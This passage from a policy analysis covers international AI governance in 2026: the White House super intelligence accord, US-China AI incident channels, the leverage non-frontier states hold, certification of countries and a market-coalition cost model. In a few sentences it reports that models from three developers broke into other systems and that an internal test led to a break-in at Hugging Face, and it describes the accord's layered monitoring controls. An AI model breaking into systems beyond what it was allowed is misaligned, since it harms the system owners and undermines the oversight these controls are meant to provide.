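| Setting standards | Technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization | Publish voluntary standards | Safety requirements that bind frontier developers everywhere |
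| Testing | International network of AI safety institutes | Compare methods and run joint tests | A right to examine closed models; members from most of the global South |
| Verifying | None | Nothing; signatories of the Call want states to explore an institution | Inspectors, agreed thresholds and consent from frontier states |
| Funding | No dedicated global fund in operation | Rely on separate aid programmes while the UN seeks money for its fund | Commitments for several years at a time |
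| Compensating | None | Nothing; victims depend on national courts | An insurance fund or an international claims procedure |

The European Union can do more than these bodies in its own market, where it can enforce duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Its powers protect a hospital in Dhaka only when a developer gives all its customers the improvements it makes to comply.

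The tasks that no international body performs, such as inspection and compensation, are the ones that would burden frontier states and their developers most. An assessment may embarrass a company, but an inspector could find that it had broken a promise, and a compensation fund would require it to pay. Governments have been willing to create bodies that hold discussions and write reports partly because those bodies cannot inspect companies or make them pay.

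Setting up verification would take years even with goodwill. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was established in July 1957, with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. At the same speed, an institution that governments began to explore in September 2026 would open in the spring of 2030. The countries behind the Call could start sharing incident reports among themselves sooner. They could agree on a common form, name a contact in each government and invite any other country to join. The reports would give the Panel evidence that didn't come from the developers.

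## Why would the states that build frontier AI agree?

An international inspectorate for AI would need the consent of the United States and China, because companies there own the models it would inspect. In autumn 2026 both governments accepted some limits on frontier AI. The United States reached one arrangement with American companies and others with China, and no other state takes part in any of them.

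### What the frontier states have accepted

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee these controls. They should also keep their models from breaking into other systems. Models from three of the six companies had already done this.

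The first deadlines are close. The companies have agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They have also committed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

The quality of the audits could vary widely. The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both pass after very different examinations. The accord also creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes him describing the approach as corporate "self-policing". Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according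 to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The auditors will report to the companies' boards, and governments such as Australia's or Kenya's have no right to see the findings.

Other governments can't see how Washington tests models either. The June order on voluntary testing before release also encourages developers to give certain operators of critical infrastructure early access (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). But the administration has kept its framework for evaluating models private, and critics fear that officials are quietly deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Without the framework, a testing team in Nairobi can't copy the tests or judge what a pass means.

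The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a further exchange by November, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The channel connects only Washington and Beijing, so if an American AI agent broke into a ministry in Dhaka, Bangladesh would get no warning through it, despite needing the warning most.

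The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. The two governments can evidently agree on a specific danger while competing over almost everything else.

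Trump's public position has moved less than these agreements suggest. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. He had also dismissed AI risks as a "hoax", The Straits Times reports. His tone then softened, and he agreed to the incident channel three days after the speech and signed the accord four days later. But he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He has accepted voluntary promises from companies and limited deals with Beijing, but still rejects rules that a wider group of states would write.

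China officially supports much more international governance. Xi said at the White House that AI should stay "always under human control". China has published a Global AI Governance Initiative, an action plan and a safety framework that covers loss of control. A mostly Chinese group of experts wrote the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which lists these documents but isn't a government text. It calls for a UN-centred system, and argues that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may harm the countries that use them. But supporting the UN commits China to little as long as the UN has no power to inspect anyone. Letting foreign testers examine a Chinese model before its release would be much better evidence that China is willing to accept limits.

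OpenAI has asked for more international coordination than its government accepts. In June 2026 it called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including slowing frontier development when needed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* credits Anthropic with the same demand, but quotes it saying only that a slowdown would probably be good if it were possible. Both companies have a commercial reason to want limits that also bind their rivals, because a developer that slowed down alone would lose customers. Three months after OpenAI's call, both signed the White House accord, which has no international element.

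### Reasons to agree

A frontier state can't protect its citizens from AI by supervising only its own developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that criminals could copy a model and use it anywhere, and that someone could release a biological agent far from where AI helped design it. If thieves ran a stolen American model on servers in a third country, probably only the police there could legally switch it off. The US government would then need a competent partner in a country it might previously have ignored.

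Companies could also save money if countries accepted each other's checks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certified systems get easier access to foreign markets and spare their makers duplicate compliance costs, and it also expects lower liability risk. If 30 countries each required their own $2 million audit, a developer would pay $60 million, whereas one audit that all 30 recognised might cost $5 million. Such savings give developers a reason to lobby for common rules, though they would presumably lobby for lenient ones.

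Being trusted abroad also has commercial and diplomatic value. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open models. If Washington let other countries test American models and promised not to cut off their access without warning, those countries would have less reason to switch to Chinese ones.

Fear of a rival's carelessness can lead to an agreement or to a faster race. Secretary-General António Guterres urged the United States and China to talk about AI as Washington and Moscow did at the height of the Cold War, according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*. Bessent argued instead that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His argument is more persuasive when neither side can check the other's promises, because a careful country might then fall behind.

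Better ways to monitor chips could make promises easier to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that governments could introduce in about a year to check where chips are, who uses them and whether anyone is using them for a prohibited purpose. The methods are meant for American export controls, but the paper suggests they could also help monitor international agreements. Knowing where a chip is doesn't show whether the model running on it is safe, so inspectors would still need to test models.

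### Reasons to refuse

A government that thinks it is far ahead has the most to lose from a limit that applies equally to everyone. Trump put the American lead over China at a year or more. Stanford HAI's comparison in March, which measured performance instead of time, found a very small gap. If the lead is that small, the United States has more to gain from a limit that China would have to obey too. But a small lead may make American officials more anxious to keep it, especially if they expect AI to decide future wars.

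Inspections could expose secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn about nuclear technology. Someone inspecting an AI company might similarly learn how it prepares its data or trains its models. China may also worry that a full inventory of its data centres could reveal smuggled American chips.

The United States also objects to outside rules on principle. Trump urged countries to leave the International Criminal Court in the same speech in which he rejected global regulation of AI. Better-designed inspections wouldn't remove this objection, but Washington might accept the same duties if Congress wrote them into American law. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into legislation.

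These motives favour narrow agreements. A shared warning about a stolen model helps both powers without reducing either's lead, and it reveals few secrets. A limit on training runs would affect everything they are competing over, so other states would need much more bargaining power to get one.

### What can other states offer or withhold?

Non-frontier states don't all want to use their bargaining power on safety. Brookings reports that the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue in July drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. A frontier state could therefore win many governments' support by offering training and computing power, while giving up very little control over its developers.

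The table sets out what non-frontier states hold. The ratings are judgements.

| Asset | How concentrated is it? | Could states act together? | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | High: the EU and a few other rich economies | Yes within the EU, harder beyond it | Strong |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Low, though few places offer cheap power quickly | Hard, because hosts compete | Moderate |
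| Critical minerals | High for some, often in China | Possible for a few producers | Strong for China, weaker for others |
| Incident data | Low: every country has some | Yes, at little cost | Modest |
| Local-language testing | High within each language | Yes, through regional centres | Weak as a threat, useful as an offer |
| UN votes | Low: one per state | Often | Weak without the power to bind |

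Market access is the strongest asset because the European Union can set one rule for 27 countries. Trager and colleagues describe how Apple, Google and Microsoft adopted European privacy policy to keep their access to that market, and find that the policy influenced regulations in at least 120 countries. This precedent is encouraging, but privacy law rarely forced a company to hold back its best product for months. A testing rule might, and developers would resist it more strongly.

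Host countries have the most influence before a developer builds a data centre. The developer may need their land and electricity, but it can usually ask a neighbouring country too. Once the data centre is running, a host could threaten to switch it off, and the United States could respond by refusing to supply new chips. Hosts may do better by offering the United States help. It wants to know whether Chinese companies are renting restricted chips abroad, and a country such as Malaysia could let inspectors check its data centres in return for the right to test American models.

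China has shown that minerals can change American policy. In October 2025, Washington suspended for a year a rule that made it harder for Chinese firms to buy restricted technology through affiliates. Bessent said this was in exchange for China's pause on new rare-earth controls, according to The Telegraph India's *Trump and Xi announce pause on rare earth controls*. China had also banned exports of minerals including gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States before suspending the ban, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

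The Democratic Republic of the Congo can't easily copy this. It mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, but most cobalt goes into batteries and Chinese companies refine most of the supply, so an embargo would hurt Chinese factories well before it affected AI labs in California. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have leverage closer to China's, because AI developers depend on their lithography machines, chip factories and memory chips. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection and would take an enormous risk by cutting off American companies.

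Countries would gain little leverage by withholding incident reports or language tests. A ministry that hid a dangerous fault in a chatbot would mainly harm its own citizens, and a developer that couldn't get Swahili tests from Kenya could hire Swahili speakers in London. By contrast, vaccine makers had no substitute for the bird flu samples that Indonesia withheld in 2007. Countries could still exchange reports for something useful. For example, a group of African regulators might share all its incident data with any developer that opened its own incident records to the group.

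General Assembly votes can create institutions but can't make powerful states obey them. In *Trump lays out his agenda as middle powers call for more cooperation*, the European Union's top diplomat, Kaja Kallas, said most countries want a world with some kind of rules, and called accountability the key question (Kelemen (2026)). The Assembly can express this view, but it can't give orders to a Californian company. Votes may have more effect on China, which presents itself as a champion of developing countries and values their support. Those countries could ask for early access to Chinese models in return for that support.

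### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose to give the size of a market legal force through jurisdictional certification. An international body would judge whether each country supervises its AI developers properly, and members would trade freely only with countries that passed. The system would work in five steps:

1. The leading AI states regulate their own developers and help other countries to set up regulators.
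2. States agree on minimum standards and create an International AI Organization.
3. The organisation audits each country's AI laws and its ability to enforce them, then certifies the country if it passes.
4. Members ban imports of AI products, and of goods made with AI, if an uncertified country was part of the supply chain.
5. Members may also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

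The standards could require each country to license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. National regulators would inspect the companies, which reduces the risk that international staff learn the companies' secrets. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to do the inspections, while its own courts imposed any penalties. Some board seats could go to the states most advanced in AI, as some at the International Atomic Energy Agency go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and others could go to non-frontier states.

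Trager and colleagues suggest a way to discourage members from ignoring the bans. A country could keep its certificate only if its own laws banned trade with uncertified countries. If Brazil kept buying from an uncertified state, it would risk losing its access to every other member. That risk would counter the free riding that usually weakens enforcement. But if a few large markets left, others could follow, and the rule could weaken or collapse.

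The ozone treaty's trade limits are an encouraging precedent, and Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international agreements linked to trade and finance laws are the most likely to achieve their objectives. But trade limits are harder to enforce on AI than on refrigerators, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to design a car's brakes. Members could start by limiting sales of AI services, where they at least know who the supplier is.

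The 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues also depends on the assumption that the leading AI states would regulate first and then extend their rules to others. In 2026 the United States has a voluntary accord instead, so a country that was supposed to help lead the system might be the first to fail an audit. The paper does allow a smaller group of states to begin alone. Belfield proposes a related agreement under which only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. That would give Washington power over other governments, but it could restrain Washington only if the Netherlands and Taiwan were willing to refuse American orders.

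### A treaty that applies above a threshold

A conditional treaty would set its heaviest duties in advance but apply them only to models that cross an agreed threshold. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a version in which a training run that uses more than a set amount of computation would trigger audits of the model, the company's protection against theft and its risk management. The institutes with the power to pause development would oversee these audits.

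The threshold determines how much the signatories give up. Scholefield and colleagues compare international proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations. By Belfield's figures, training took 2 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023. The lowest threshold would therefore cover a seven-year-old model, and even the highest would cover every leading model today. A threshold anywhere in that range would place heavy duties on the United States and China as soon as they signed.

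A threshold based on dangerous abilities might be easier to accept. Governments could agree that training must stop if a model lets untrained people make a biological weapon, and neither power would know in advance whose model would reach that point first. But such abilities are hard to measure. Scholefield and colleagues cite a researcher, Righetti, who warns that a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help anyone build a weapon. He suggests seeking evidence that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts.

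Other researchers want developers to prove that a model is safe, so that governments don't have to prove it is dangerous. Training would then stop, rather than continue, when the evidence is unclear. Frontier states will probably prefer to put the burden of proof on governments, at least for their own companies.

Any threshold would need regular revision, with proposals ranging from once a year to every couple of months. The treaty could also be written to take effect only after both the United States and China had joined. Neither would then have to slow down alone, though each could block the treaty by staying out.

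### How large must a market coalition be?

If a frontier state won't join either arrangement willingly, other countries could make refusal expensive. As an illustration, suppose its developers sell $100 billion of AI abroad each year and keep $30 billion as profit. Testing and audits would cost them $3 billion. A group of countries announces it will ban the developers' products unless the state accepts the rules.

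Compliance pays when the profit at risk is larger than its cost:

s × p × 30 > C

Here s is the coalition's share of foreign sales, p is the chance that it enforces the ban, and C is the cost of complying in billions of dollars. If everybody expects the ban to happen, p is 1 and the coalition needs just over 10% of the market. But the government might also count the delay to its strongest models as a $6 billion cost because of their military value, which would raise C to 9.

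| Chance of enforcement | Market share needed if C = 3 | Market share needed if C = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 25% | 40% | More than the whole market |

National income gives a rough idea of who could reach these shares. The EU has about a quarter of the world's economic output outside the United States. If AI sales followed the same pattern, the EU alone could make American developers accept the cheaper rules but not the more expensive ones. Adding Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea would raise the share to nearly 40%, which would be enough if enforcement were certain. African countries together have only about 3%, so they would need to join a richer group to have much effect.

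A coalition just above the threshold is fragile. If Japan and the United Kingdom left, the share would drop to about 29%. A $9 billion compliance cost would then exceed the benefit of complying, and the remaining members would have banned useful products for nothing.

The member countries will also carry out the ban only if they value the added safety more than what they lose, and the developers can do the same calculation. Suppose the members get $20 billion more value from the banned models each year than they pay for them. Without a substitute, they would lose all of it. If they could switch to a certified rival that gave them $16 billion in net value, the ban would cost them only $4 billion a year.

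### Does dependence make the threat empty?

Sceptics doubt that a country can credibly threaten to give up AI that its hospitals and banks depend on. Washington can also cut off supplies first, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces such controls back to the 2022 limits on chip sales to China. In the model above, dependence on foreign AI raises the members' losses and lowers the chance (p) that they enforce a ban. If p fell to 25%, even a coalition that included every foreign customer couldn't make the more expensive rules worthwhile.

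America's allies could lose more than access to AI if they restrict American models. The Standard reports that Washington threatened to take Greenland by force before it signed a security deal with Denmark and Greenland in September. A Danish minister deciding whether to ban an American model would have to consider Denmark's security as well as its access to software. China could put similar pressure on its trading partners.

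This is a strong argument against threatening a total ban, but a coalition could make a more limited threat. It could let users keep the models they already have and refuse only new ones that had not been independently tested. A hospital might then wait a few months for an upgrade, but it would not have to switch anything off. Developers would have more reason to believe this threat because the coalition's members would lose less by carrying it out.

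Developers might lose less too, since customers would keep paying for the older models. But if OpenAI accepted the tests and Anthropic refused, OpenAI could sell its newest model across the coalition while Anthropic could not. The coalition would need only one good developer to accept the tests to give the others a reason to follow. If they all refused, the coalition's members would have to rely on open models or wait.

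The United States also harms itself when it uses its power. Every sudden cut-off gives customers another reason to choose Chinese models or build their own, and American developers need foreign revenue to help pay for their next data centres. The 2025 deal on rare earths showed that the United States will relax a technology control when keeping it does too much harm to American interests.

Market pressure works less well on models that are not for sale. A coalition could make access to its market depend on how a company conducts internal tests, such as the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would have no comparable leverage over a military laboratory.
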